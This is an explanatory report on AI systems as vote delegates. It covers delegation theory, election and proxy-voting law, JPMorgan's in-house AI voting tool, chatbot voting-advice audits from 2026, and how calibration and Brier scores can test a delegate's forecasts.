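# AI systems as vote delegates: calibration, track records and the case for trust

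## What an AI vote delegate is asked to decide

An AI vote delegate is an AI system that casts a vote belonging to someone else, the principal, or recommends a vote that the principal adopts without reviewing it. The principal might be a citizen deciding on a ballot measure or an investment fund with shares in hundreds of companies. Nearly every proposed delegate is built on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and answers in text. The delegate's mandate sets out which questions it covers, what instructions and limits apply, and how the principal can take the vote back.

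Most AI vote delegates are still only proposals. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) imagines every citizen having an AI agent that votes on each bill according to the citizen's views. The citizen would decide how much freedom to give the agent and when to step in. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a similar system that is already running publicly, where AI agents take part in discussions on people's behalf, based on their stated views.

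AI vote delegates are attractive mostly because they could save voters time. Few people can study every question that affects them, so systems of direct democracy limit the number of questions they put to voters. Switzerland typically votes four times a year and requires 100,000 signatures before a popular initiative reaches the ballot. Ford's *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) says this signature requirement helps keep the number of questions manageable. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) suggests that a ballot could have hundreds of items if voters had AI help.

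### Older ways of handing over a vote

Companies have long allowed a shareholder to name another person, a proxy, to vote the shares. The large fund managers BlackRock and Vanguard now let investors either vote directly or leave the vote to the fund's management, according to *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023).

An elected representative holds a wider power, which covers questions that nobody could list on election day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes two formal ties between representative and voters: authorisation, the process that gives the representative the position, and accountability, which lets voters punish a representative who ignores them. It also covers the political theorist Jane Mansbridge's contrast between two ways of getting a representative to do what the voters want. Voters can monitor the representative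 and threaten removal, or they can put in the effort beforehand to pick someone who already wants the same things. The second approach looks better for an AI delegate. The threat of lost business may discipline the company that sells the system, but a principal can hardly count on it to influence the software as an election influences a politician, so most of the effort has to go into choosing and testing the system before it votes.

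Liquid democracy lies between voting on everything oneself and electing a parliament. On each issue, a member either votes or passes the vote to a person of their choice. Members can choose different people for different subjects, such as a doctor for health and a local economist for the economy, and can take their votes back at any time. Whoever receives a vote may also pass it on. This separates liquid democracy from standard proxy voting, where, as *Liquid Democracy* (2016) points out, the proxy cannot pass the vote on.

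A six-voter example from the proceedings *CEE e|Dem and e|Gov Days 2020* (2020) shows how delegated votes add up. Ann delegates to Bob, Bob and Carl delegate to Dan, and Dan delegates to Eve. Franck delegates to nobody. Eve casts five votes and Franck casts one. If Bob delegates to Franck instead, Ann's vote moves with his, without any action by her and perhaps without her knowledge. Eve and Franck then cast three votes each.

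*Modeling Liquid Democracy*, by Grossi, Nitsche and Papasotiropoulos, traces vote delegation to Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), who proposed in 1884 that candidates could transfer the votes they had received. Gordon Tullock suggested in 1967 that citizens might vote directly or delegate, James Miller added recall and delegation by issue in 1969, and Bryan Ford worked out chains of delegation in 2002. Hall's *Liquid Democracy* (2025) finds uses in shareholder decisions and in blockchain governance, including decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which holders of a digital token run by voting, with software counting the votes on a blockchain. It also reports low participation and concentrated votes.

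Ford's arithmetic explains why people keep returning to delegation by subject. In a country with a million policy topics, arranged in six levels with each topic splitting into ten, a voter who follows one narrow topic closely needs at most nine delegation choices per level, or 54 in total, to have a say in all the rest. That is still a lot of choices, though many voters would presumably give several branches to the same person. An AI delegate would reduce the number to one, but it would also give a single system influence over every topic, which is the kind of general power that delegation by subject was supposed to break up.

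### When advice becomes delegation

Some people already use voting advice applications, websites where users enter their opinions and see how closely each candidate or party matches them. Ford cites a 2012 survey in which 20 to 40% of the electorate in several European countries had used one in recent elections. Someone who weighs the result against other things before marking the ballot has taken advice but still made the decision.

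If the same voter stops reading and just copies the recommendation, the voter still marks the ballot, but the system decides what goes on it. The definition at the start therefore counts this as delegation, along with the case where the system submits the vote itself. The law may well treat the two cases differently, but the quality of the decision is the same, because in both cases no person checks the answer before it counts.

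The shift from advice to delegation could be gradual. AI Frontiers begins with an assistant that recommends candidates and ballot choices. In the second step, the assistant need not consult voters whose history makes their position on a new measure clear, and it asks them when it cannot determine their position with confidence. In the third step, which AI Frontiers raises "far more speculatively", voters authorise the assistant to vote. As this report uses the term, delegation starts at the second step if the voter goes along with whatever the assistant concludes.

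The vote count also doesn't show which voters followed advice without reading it. Ford urges extreme caution about the practice, but argues that nobody can stop voters from following algorithms without taking away their privacy and freedom of choice. He would rather have the practice disclosed. An electronic voting system could offer advice tools as plug-ins, as long as their code is public and the system publishes how many voters used each one.

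### Instructed delegate or trustee

A delegate will eventually disagree with its principal about how to vote. An instructed delegate then votes as the principal would, while a trustee votes as it judges best for the principal. Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book on representation is still where most discussions start, called the dispute over which is right the "mandate-independence controversy".

The classic case for a representative's independence is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, from 1774. A colleague had told the voters that their instructions should bind their member of parliament. Burke disagreed: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Part of his argument was that legislation is a matter of reason, so it makes no sense to reach the verdict before the discussion, or to leave it to people three hundred miles from where the arguments take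 place. This applies fairly well to software. A system that has processed the full text of a measure and forty studies of similar ones has material that its principal lacks, and binding it to the principal's first impression keeps it from using that material.

The other half of Burke's view applies poorly to AI delegates. He held that a member of parliament served the nation and should set Bristol's interest aside when it conflicted with the good of the whole. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, shows that Burke even treated an interest as something objective, "the agricultural interest" rather than the interest of any particular farmers. A trustee in the sense used here works for its principal, so a system that voted for its own idea of the general good against the principal's wishes would not be acting as a trustee.

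The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places James Madison on the opposite side, citing his warning that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Representatives should have independence only if their judgment is good, and voters cannot assume that it will be. Pitkin sided with neither view. She argued that a representative must act independently and in the principal's interest while staying responsive to what the principal wants, so lasting conflict between representative and principal is a sign that something is wrong.

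Liquid democracy raises the same question more sharply, because voters can recall their votes instantly. In *Political Representation in Liquid Democracy*, Valsangiacomo (2021) argues that voters pick proxies whose convictions match theirs and then mostly let them decide, even though instant recall might seem to reduce a proxy to following orders. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies the distinction between delegates and trustees to LLMs that decide or recommend on people's behalf.

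Andrew Rehfeld, another theorist in the Encyclopedia's account, argues that the old dispute over delegates and trustees combines separate questions: whose good a representative pursues, whose judgment they rely on, and how much the threat of sanctions influences them. A representative can act like an instructed delegate on one and like a trustee on another. This makes an attractive division of labour possible in a policy vote, because such a vote involves two different sorts of judgment.

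### Forecasts and values

Voting on a policy involves predicting what it will do and judging whether that is worth having. In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a form of government of the same name that separates the two tasks. Citizens would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, to be calculated after the fact. Speculators would then bet on what that measure would be if a proposed policy passed and what it would be if the policy failed. Each bet would be called off if its condition was not met. If the market clearly expected welfare to be higher with the policy, the policy would become law.

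Hanson objects that ordinary democracy adopts policies that informed people knew beforehand were bad. He does not want to put those people in charge, because they might serve themselves. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described democracy as a system for aggregating values joined to one for aggregating information, and said he would replace only the information part.

In 2026, Scott Alexander made a related proposal for AI on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Companies train their chatbots to avoid opinions on controversial questions, which he thinks is mostly wise but wastes good reasoning. He suggests that chatbots make forecasts instead, because a forecast lies somewhere between opinion and fact, and a developer can show that a method works by scoring its predictions. If a user asks how to vote in a presidential election, the system should describe what the world might look like under each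 candidate and then discuss with the user which is better, without naming a choice itself.

This is advice, which the voter can reject, as Alexander himself did. He asked two commercial forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. He and his allies had been putting money and energy into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside what these systems were probably good at. He admitted that this was "a bad look". Whether or not he was right, a full delegate would not have given him that choice.

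### A minimum-wage ballot

A made-up ballot measure to raise a city's minimum wage from $15 to $18 an hour shows how the two parts combine. Suppose, for simplicity, that either low-paid workers gain without notable job losses or their employment falls by more than 2%. The voter scores the first outcome at +3, the second at −5, and rejecting the measure, which leaves things as they are, at 0.

Write *p* for the probability that the measure causes the job losses. (A recession could also cut employment by 2%, but that would be no reason to vote against the measure.) The expected score of a yes vote is then

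3 × (1 − *p*) − 5 × *p* = 3 − 8*p*.

At a forecast of 25%, the expected score is +1.0, which is above 0, so the delegate should vote yes. The score falls to zero at *p* = 3/8, or 37.5%, and above that the delegate should vote no. A second voter values the good outcome equally, but she has seen how long-term unemployment affects a family and scores the losses at −10. Her expected score is 3 − 13*p*, so her delegate should vote no above 3/13, or about 23.1%.

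| | First voter | Second voter |
|---|---|---|
| Score if low-paid workers gain | +3 | +3 |
| Score if their employment falls by more than 2% | −5 | −10 |
| Expected score at a 25% forecast | +1.0 | −0.25 |
| Forecast at which the vote flips | 37.5% | 23.1% |
| Vote at a 25% forecast | Yes | No |

The two voters accept the same forecast but should vote in opposite ways. With a better forecast, they should both vote the same way only if it falls below 23.1% or above 37.5%.

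How accurate the delegate has to be also depends on whose vote it holds. A 25% forecast could be twelve points too low and the delegate would still vote correctly for the first voter, but if the forecast were two points too high, it would vote wrongly for the second. How accurately the delegate must know the scores also depends on the voter. At a 25% forecast, it could mistake the first voter's −5 for anything milder than −9 and still vote correctly.

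The example also shows how the roles of instructed delegate and trustee could be divided. Say the first voter has a hunch that job losses are only 10% likely, while the delegate, after reading the research, puts them at 45%. An instructed delegate in the full sense votes yes, as the voter would have done. A delegate that takes its values from the voter and its forecasts from the evidence gets an expected score of −0.6 and votes no. Many principals would want the second arrangement, which is arguably the reason to use a capable system. But it will sometimes vote differently from how they would have voted, either because it has spotted something they missed or because it has made a mistake.

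The economist Tyler Cowen, in a comment on futarchy, doubted that values and beliefs can be separated so easily, and the example partly supports him. The −5 depends on beliefs about how long people stay out of work and what happens to them meanwhile. Somebody also had to choose a 2% fall as the threshold and decide to leave out prices and small businesses. A delegate can address some of this by forecasting more outcomes and asking the voter to score each one, although the number of questions grows quickly. Most people also don't have such scores already in mind. AI Frontiers stresses that political preferences form through education, discussion and debate, so a system that asks for them may help shape them. Separating values from beliefs is still useful for finding out where a vote went wrong, even if the line between them is blurry.

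Before handing over a vote like this one, the principal has to establish that the delegate's forecasts are good, its values are the right ones (the −5 or the −10), and its execution is loyal. Good forecasts have to be calibrated, so that events given a 25% chance happen about 25% of the time. Loyal execution means that the system casts the vote those forecasts and values imply, whatever its maker would prefer and whatever an outsider has slipped into the documents it reads. The vote alone will not reveal a failure in any of these. If the first voter's delegate votes no, it may have put the job losses at 40%, used the second voter's scores, or been tampered with.

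## Checking whether the vote may be handed over

Before testing how well an AI system votes, a principal needs to know whether the system is allowed to vote on their behalf. Public elections don't allow this, although little prevents a voter from copying the system's answers onto the ballot. An investment manager can use an AI system to vote clients' shares, but stays responsible for the result. In a DAO, the software generally accepts a vote from any account with enough tokens, whoever or whatever controls it.

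### Public elections

Democracies mostly require voters to cast their votes personally and in secret. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires secret ballots. Germany's Federal Electoral Act rules out voting through a representative. In the United States, the Voting Rights Act lets voters who are blind, disabled or unable to read or write choose a helper, as long as it isn't their employer or an agent of their union. The helper has no authority to decide what goes on the ballot.

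Great Britain is a useful test case because it allows proxies. Voters who can't get to the polling station, for instance because of illness or work, can apply for someone else to vote on their behalf. The proxy must be registered and eligible to vote in that election. Since the Elections Act 2022, one person can act for at most four voters, and no more than two of them can be ordinary voters living in the country (the others must be overseas or armed forces voters).

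An AI system can't register to vote, so it fails the first requirement. Even if Parliament dropped that requirement, the cap on proxies, which keeps anyone from collecting votes in bulk, would still be a problem because a single system might serve a million voters.

Ballot secrecy also makes it hard to check a delegate. A British voter can tell a proxy how to vote but can't look up the ballot afterwards, so the voter has to choose someone trustworthy. A voter who delegates to an AI would want a record of each vote to check the system. But an abusive partner or a vote buyer could demand to see the same record, and the secret ballot exists to stop people from proving how they voted.

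For now, then, an AI system can only advise in public elections, unless a voter or a human proxy copies its answers unread.

### How voters used chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Some American voters came close to handing their votes to an AI in the 2026 primaries. Several described their experiences in *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times article republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to vote. It declined at first, but after she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting, it advised her to back the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass. Robert Siebelink, whose ballot listed 61 candidates for governor of California, uploaded it and filled it out in under half an hour.

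These voters checked the answers to very different degrees. Rikki Powers, in Baltimore, opened some of the links to make sure he liked his candidates. He spent an hour on his ballot, down from about 20 hours the time before. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a school board forum and then checked its picks with friends who followed local politics. Chris Johnson, a Republican in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. He felt "a bit lazy" and wasn't sure that everything in the answer was correct.

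Taylor's first attempt failed because of Claude's neutrality training. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company explains that it wants Claude to help users reach their own conclusions rather than steer them. Before each launch, it tests whether the model handles opposing political views equally well. A model that defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence scores poorly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. But these rules don't prevent a recommendation once the user has supplied the values. Taylor's second question was about which candidate fitted her politics, and Claude answered it. (Whether models lean politically in the votes they recommend is a separate question.)

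Anecdotes like these don't show how common the practice is. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses a sample of real conversations from April and May 2026, which Anthropic anonymised and sorted by topic. Politics made up about half a percent of US conversations, ranking 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and more than 20% produced an analysis or summary. Only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation, or roughly 15 in every 100,000 US conversations.

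The true figure for voting advice could be higher, because each conversation is labelled by its main output, and a long comparison of candidates that ends with a suggestion might count as analysis. It could also be lower, because the political category includes public records, and a recommendation there need not concern a vote. The data also leave out ChatGPT and Gemini.

Elections seem to increase political use. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May. In the eight with enough data to compare with April, the political share rose from about 0.4% to 0.5%, while it barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. Free Systems estimates the effect at about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Eight states is a small sample, but when Free Systems ran the same comparison on 210 topics, only two rose more than politics. It then used Oregon, which had the highest turnout of the May primaries,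 to project a political share of around 0.7% for November. This extrapolation from one state is crude, and none of the data come from the general election.

### What the advice was worth

In Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, Scott Alexander compared Claude's advice with his own decisions. He described his politics to Claude in a few lines, named three political writers he likes and asked about each race on his ballot in California's June primary. Of ten races where he started out undecided, Claude recommended his eventual choice in five and his second choice in three. In the other two, he could see Claude's reasoning but disagreed.

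Alexander was pleased with the result. If he had not had time to do the research properly, he would have trusted Claude over a party line or a newspaper endorsement. But handing over the ballot would have changed five of his ten votes, so the result looks much less impressive as delegation. The test may even overstate how closely Claude matched his judgment, since he read its advice before deciding and it could have influenced him. He traced some of the disagreements to things he had left out of his instructions, such as his habit of casting "fun" or conscience votes in races that don't matter.

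One of his questions was about policy, a proposal to renew a $48 annual property tax for a community college district. Claude described the district's past financial trouble and reported that a flooring contractor working for the district had supplied about half of the campaign's money, then weakly recommended voting yes. A voter who saw only the recommendation would have missed the reasons to doubt it.

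A voter who gets bad advice about procedure can lose their vote altogether. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an audit for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six chatbots on questions about registration, identification, deadlines and mail voting. The researchers asked 15 questions for each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, with web search switched on. They had compiled the correct answers beforehand, mainly from official sources.

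| Model | Accurate and complete answers in English | Drop in Spanish (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | More than 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | More than 20 |
| Muse Spark | 61% | More than 20 |

Across all six chatbots, 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong. Another 16% got the main point right but left out something that could cause the voter problems, such as a step required for officials to accept the ballot. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, a day late. The chatbots did much better when a question contained a false claim about election fraud or voting machines, and none endorsed such claims more than 4% of the time.

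The ranking is only approximate. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question once, and they picked states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes errors more likely than in a typical state. They also had to question Muse Spark by hand, and reached the other five through developer interfaces that may behave differently from the apps voters use. None of the questions asked whom to vote for, so the error rates don't apply to advice on candidates.

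The audit suggests that web search alone won't fix the problem. In Anthropic's own tests, Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of questions about the midterms. The model still has to find the current rule for the right state and notice the exceptions, and in the audit it gave a complete and accurate answer less than two-thirds of the time. Voters can fairly easily avoid this problem by checking deadlines and identification rules with their local election office, whatever role the chatbot plays in choosing candidates.

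### Company shares

Company law is more flexible about who decides. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, lets a shareholder authorise "another person or persons" to vote by proxy. Software isn't a legal person, so an AI system presumably can't be the named proxy. But the person or firm that holds the vote can use software to work out how to cast it. For shares owned by an investment fund, the adviser that manages the fund usually holds the vote.

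The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates these advisers in the United States. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, from 2 December 2026, restates the two duties advisers owe clients when voting. The duty of care requires an adviser to have a reasonable understanding of the client's objectives and vote in the client's best interest. The adviser should also investigate enough to avoid basing votes on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to disclose conflicts of interest and get the client's informed consent to them.

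An adviser that lets an LLM choose its votes would still owe both duties. If the model missed a company's corrected filing, the adviser would have to show that it had taken reasonable steps to catch such mistakes. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins told a New York audience the day after the guidance came out that advisers remain responsible for their votes even when they use proxy advisory firms. There seems to be no reason to hold them less responsible when they use an AI tool.

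Proxy advisers, the firms that tell investors how to vote their shares, already raise most of the questions that an AI delegate does. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis dominate this business. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, Brian Daly, director of the SEC's Division of Investment Management, criticised how investors use them. He said that many investment advisers adopt a proxy adviser's recommendations as their default votes. They can override a default, but that takes effort. He asked whether clients benefit from an investment adviser's own expertise if its votes on non-routine matters are almost identical to the proxy adviser's standard policy.

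Daly also raised a legal risk. US law requires investors to disclose when they act as a group and together own more than 5% of a company's shares. He said there was "real concern" that habitually following one proxy adviser's recommendations could make an investment adviser part of such a group. The same reasoning might apply to firms that all follow one AI model.

### JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

JPMorgan's asset management arm has gone furthest in replacing proxy advisers with AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the firm, which manages more than $7 trillion, had cut ties with ISS and Glass Lewis and would rely solely on Proxy IQ, an internal AI platform. The Daily Upside quotes an internal memo that confirms the main points. The memo describes JPMorgan as the first major investment firm to stop relying on outside proxy advisers for its US votes. It describes Proxy IQ as a tool that analyses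 the firm's own data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings.

Other details, including the date, are less certain. Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the break was "effective immediately", while RTTNews' *JPMorgan Scraps Proxy Advisers, Shifts U.S. Shareholder Voting To In-house AI* (2026) gives a start date of 1 April, after a three-month transition. Both cite the memo. The two dates may mark different stages, with the contracts ending first and the new process starting later.

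The bigger question is who makes the decision. Proxy IQ appears to be formally an adviser, although "rely solely" on an AI platform sounds like full delegation. Mayer Brown's *New Proxy Advisor Developments* (2026) quotes a passage from the Journal in which Proxy IQ gives recommendations to portfolio managers, the people who run the funds. Net Zero Investor adds that JPMorgan keeps responsibility for the decisions and that Broadridge, an outside company, carries out the votes. Whether Proxy IQ is a delegate in practice depends on how often the managers look at a recommendation before approving it. A client could reasonably ask JPMorgan how many recommendations the managers reject.

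Moving the work in-house also brings back conflicts of interest. The SEC's staff once indicated, in letters it has since withdrawn, that investment advisers could avoid their own conflicts by passing votes to an outside proxy adviser. A bank that builds its own voting system may also lend to the companies whose directors are up for election, or want their business. It would have to disclose such a conflict to its clients, but they would have little chance of spotting its influence in the model's recommendations.

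Wells Fargo has reportedly changed its share-voting system too, but a change of system doesn't by itself show that AI now decides the votes.

### What the SEC has said about AI

Daly ended his January speech with what he called a "plug" for AI. He described an agent that could read hundreds of proxy statements (the documents companies send out before shareholder meetings), compare them with an adviser's stated values, and produce voting recommendations almost for free. He said that AI, done properly, "enhances—not replaces—human judgment". But he also said that advisers would have to train these agents and review what they produce, and that any use would have to take account of transparency, auditability and the adviser's duties to clients.

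This supports using AI for advice but doesn't endorse it as a delegate. Daly also made clear that he wasn't speaking for the Commission. NDTV Profit's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI For Proxy Votes* contrasts his enthusiasm with the caution of Gary Gensler, SEC chair under President Biden, who warned about many firms depending on the same few AI providers.

Daly's condition about human review may also be harder to meet than it sounds. He himself complained that investors who use proxy advisers rarely bother to override a default. If an AI agent fills in hundreds of recommendations overnight, those become defaults too, and reviewing each one properly would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

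### Choosing not to vote

The December guidance adds an earlier step, which is to ask whether the adviser should vote at all. It focuses on passive strategies, such as index funds that hold every share in an index. An adviser and client can agree that the adviser won't vote, or will only vote "abstain" so that enough shares are present for a valid meeting. The guidance cites research by Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, who found that about 3% of meetings would lack enough shares if index funds stayed away. An adviser can also agree to vote only on specific matters, and K&L Gates' *Proxy Voting Gets An Opt-Out Button* (2026) gives mergers as an example.

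*SEC Publishes Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities for Investment Advisers* (Newsfile, 2026) lists two other options. One is mirror voting, in which the adviser follows the votes of the other shareholders. Suppose an index fund holds 1,000 shares and the other shareholders cast 600 votes for a proposal and 400 against. Mirroring them in proportion, the fund adds 600 votes for and 400 against, which leaves support at 60%. The fund has voted without influencing the result, so it needs no forecast or judgment from anyone.

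Pass-through voting lets a fund's investors decide how to vote. Bloomberg's *SEC urges BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street to advise clients on proxy votes* (2026) notes that State Street and some other managers already offer it in many funds. Individual investors would probably want an AI delegate most in these funds, because someone with a few thousand dollars in an index fund may have a say in hundreds of companies and no time to study any of them. In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall describes building one with Claude and trying it on a shareholder proposal at Microsoft.

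Cheap AI analysis also weakens one of the arguments for not voting. The SEC has long accepted that an adviser may skip a vote that would cost the client more than it is worth, and fewer votes fit that description if the research costs almost nothing. Cheaper research doesn't affect Daly's other argument, that a fund whose only job is to track an index may have no reason to take a position on how companies are run.

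### Automatic voting without AI

Individual shareholders can already automate some votes without AI. In September 2025, SEC staff raised no objection to an Exxon Mobil programme in which individual investors give a standing instruction to vote their shares as the company's board recommends. Investors can apply the instruction to every question or leave out contested board elections and major transactions such as mergers. Exxon reminds them of the instruction every year, and they can cancel it at any time or override it by voting themselves at a particular meeting.

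This too is delegation, but the main difference from using an AI delegate is that the votes are predictable. An investor who signs up knows that their shares will be voted as the board recommends, and can decide whether the board deserves that support. If the investor instead tells an AI system to "support good governance", they don't know how it will vote on next year's proposals. The AI might well serve the investor better, since it can oppose a bad board, but relying on it requires more trust.

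### DAOs

DAOs place the fewest obstacles in the way of an AI delegate. Many count votes with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, based on a design that the lending service Compound popularized. To delegate, a token holder sends the contract the delegate's address, and the contract adds the holder's tokens to the delegate's voting weight. An address works like an account number, and anyone with its secret cryptographic key can act from it. When the delegate votes, the contract checks the signature and the weight and records the choice.

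The contract never checks whether a delegate is human. It has no electoral roll and no equivalent of Britain's cap on proxies, so a program with a key can collect votes from thousands of holders. The design is stricter than liquid democracy in one respect, because a delegate can't pass on the votes it receives.

The holder can name a new delegate at any time, but contracts of this type generally count the weight each address held when voting on a proposal opened, so the change affects only proposals that open for voting later. If an owner has 10,000 tokens delegated to an AI when voting opens and discovers a day later that it is about to vote the wrong way, withdrawing the tokens won't change that vote. The owner would have to withdraw them before voting opens, which means finding out in advance how the delegate intends to vote.

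Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, and the NEAR blockchain project have both proposed designs for AI delegates. CyberGov may be a working example. It operates on Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders vote on proposals directly or through delegates. The blockchain publicly records how much voting weight an address had and how it voted on each proposal, so anyone thinking of delegating their tokens to such a system can check both. These records don't show whether a person read or changed the model's answer before the vote went in. To find that out, token holders would need the operator to publish the model's answers before each vote closes.

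## Scoring the system's calibration

Testing a delegate's forecasts takes many forecasts whose outcomes are known, because a single outcome won't show whether they are any good. If a system put the chance of job losses at 25% and the losses came, its estimate may still have been right.

### From forecasts to a diagram

The principal starts with questions that will have a yes-or-no answer by a fixed date, such as whether a city's unemployment rate will be above 5% next June, and records the system's probability for each in advance. Once the answers are known, the principal sorts the forecasts into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and calculates how often the events in each bin happened. Psychologists test people in the same way. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives the example of a bridge player who forecasts whether she will win each hand.

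A reliability diagram plots the results, with stated probability along the bottom and observed frequency up the side. A calibrated system's points lie close to the diagonal. If events given a 25% chance happened 40% of the time, their point lies well above the diagonal. An overconfident system produces a line that is too flat, because events it called nearly certain happen less often than stated and events it nearly ruled out happen more often. The expected calibration error (ECE), a common summary figure, is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

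A reliability diagram can change greatly with the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different. Their method instead uses the data to set the bins. It sorts the forecasts and merges neighbours wherever a higher forecast goes with a lower observed frequency, until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. It also draws a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points would stray by chance.

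The band relies on the forecasts being roughly independent, which policy forecasts often aren't, since one recession can decide a dozen questions about jobs. Still, a principal should either use a method like this or set the bins beforehand, because a vendor who can try different numbers of bins can pick the most flattering diagram.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, needs no bins. Write *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for one forecast is

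(*p* − *y*)²

and the system's score is the average over all its forecasts. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster gave the event probability *p*, the score is −ln *p* if it happened and −ln(1 − *p*) if it didn't. An 80% forecast therefore scores 0.22 if the event happened and 1.61 if it didn't.

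Both are what statisticians call strictly proper scoring rules. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, a rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. It is strictly proper if any other report leads to a worse expected score. For the Brier score, a few lines of algebra show this. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is

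*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change the last term. The first term is zero when *p* equals *q* and grows the more the forecaster overstates or understates its confidence.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. One is to score the plain gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. A forecaster who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.42 by saying 70%, but a better score of 0.30 by saying 100%. Training a system on that score would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

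Counting how often the forecast falls on the right side of 50% is another poor way to score a delegate's forecasts. That rule is proper but not strictly proper, because 51% and 99% get the same score. In the minimum-wage vote, the first voter should vote yes at 25% and no at 45%, but the rule scores those two forecasts the same.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens, a system that gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 on the Brier rule, and one that gave it 0.1% scores barely worse, at 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, notes that the logarithmic score's sensitivity to small probabilities can be good or bad, depending on what one wants to reward. It seems useful for policy votes that carry a small risk of disaster, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% could decide the vote.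 But a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens makes the logarithmic score infinite, however good the rest of the record is.

### Three forecasters

A poor Brier score can come from misplaced confidence or from a lack of insight. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the two in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms by comparing the scores of three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, a corrected set that replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed for it, and a set that always gives the base rate, meaning the share of all the events that happened. Calibration error is how much the correction improves the original score. Discrimination (or "resolution", in the forecasting literature) is how much better the corrected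 forecasts score than the base-rate forecasts. Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecasts, which depends only on the questions.

Suppose three forecasters predict the same 100 events, and 50 of them happen. Forecaster A gives every event a 50% chance. Forecaster B gives half of them an 80% chance, and 40 of those 50 happen. B gives the other half a 20% chance, and 10 of those 50 happen. Forecaster C divides the events the same way but gives them chances of 95% and 5%.

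B is off by 0.2 on 80 questions and by 0.8 on the other 20, so its average squared error is (80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64) / 100 = 0.16. C does better than B on the 80 questions, but its squared error is 0.9025 on each of the 20 mistakes, which raises its average to 0.1825.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 50% | 80% or 20% | 95% or 5% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
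| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.1825 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

A is perfectly calibrated but useless. C is badly calibrated, but its forecasts contain as much information as B's, and a principal with C's past forecasts can recover that information by reading every "95%" as 80% and every "5%" as 20%. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that statistics can in principle always correct calibration this way, but can't add discrimination. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, prove that the correction also works as the forecasts come in. The user replaces each probability with the frequency observed on earlier occasions when the system gave that same probability. In the long run, this removes the calibration error from the Brier score, whatever the sequence of events.

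The logarithmic score penalizes C more heavily. If C said 99% and 1% instead, its Brier score would be 0.196, still better than A's, but its logarithmic score would be 0.93, clearly worse than A's 0.69.

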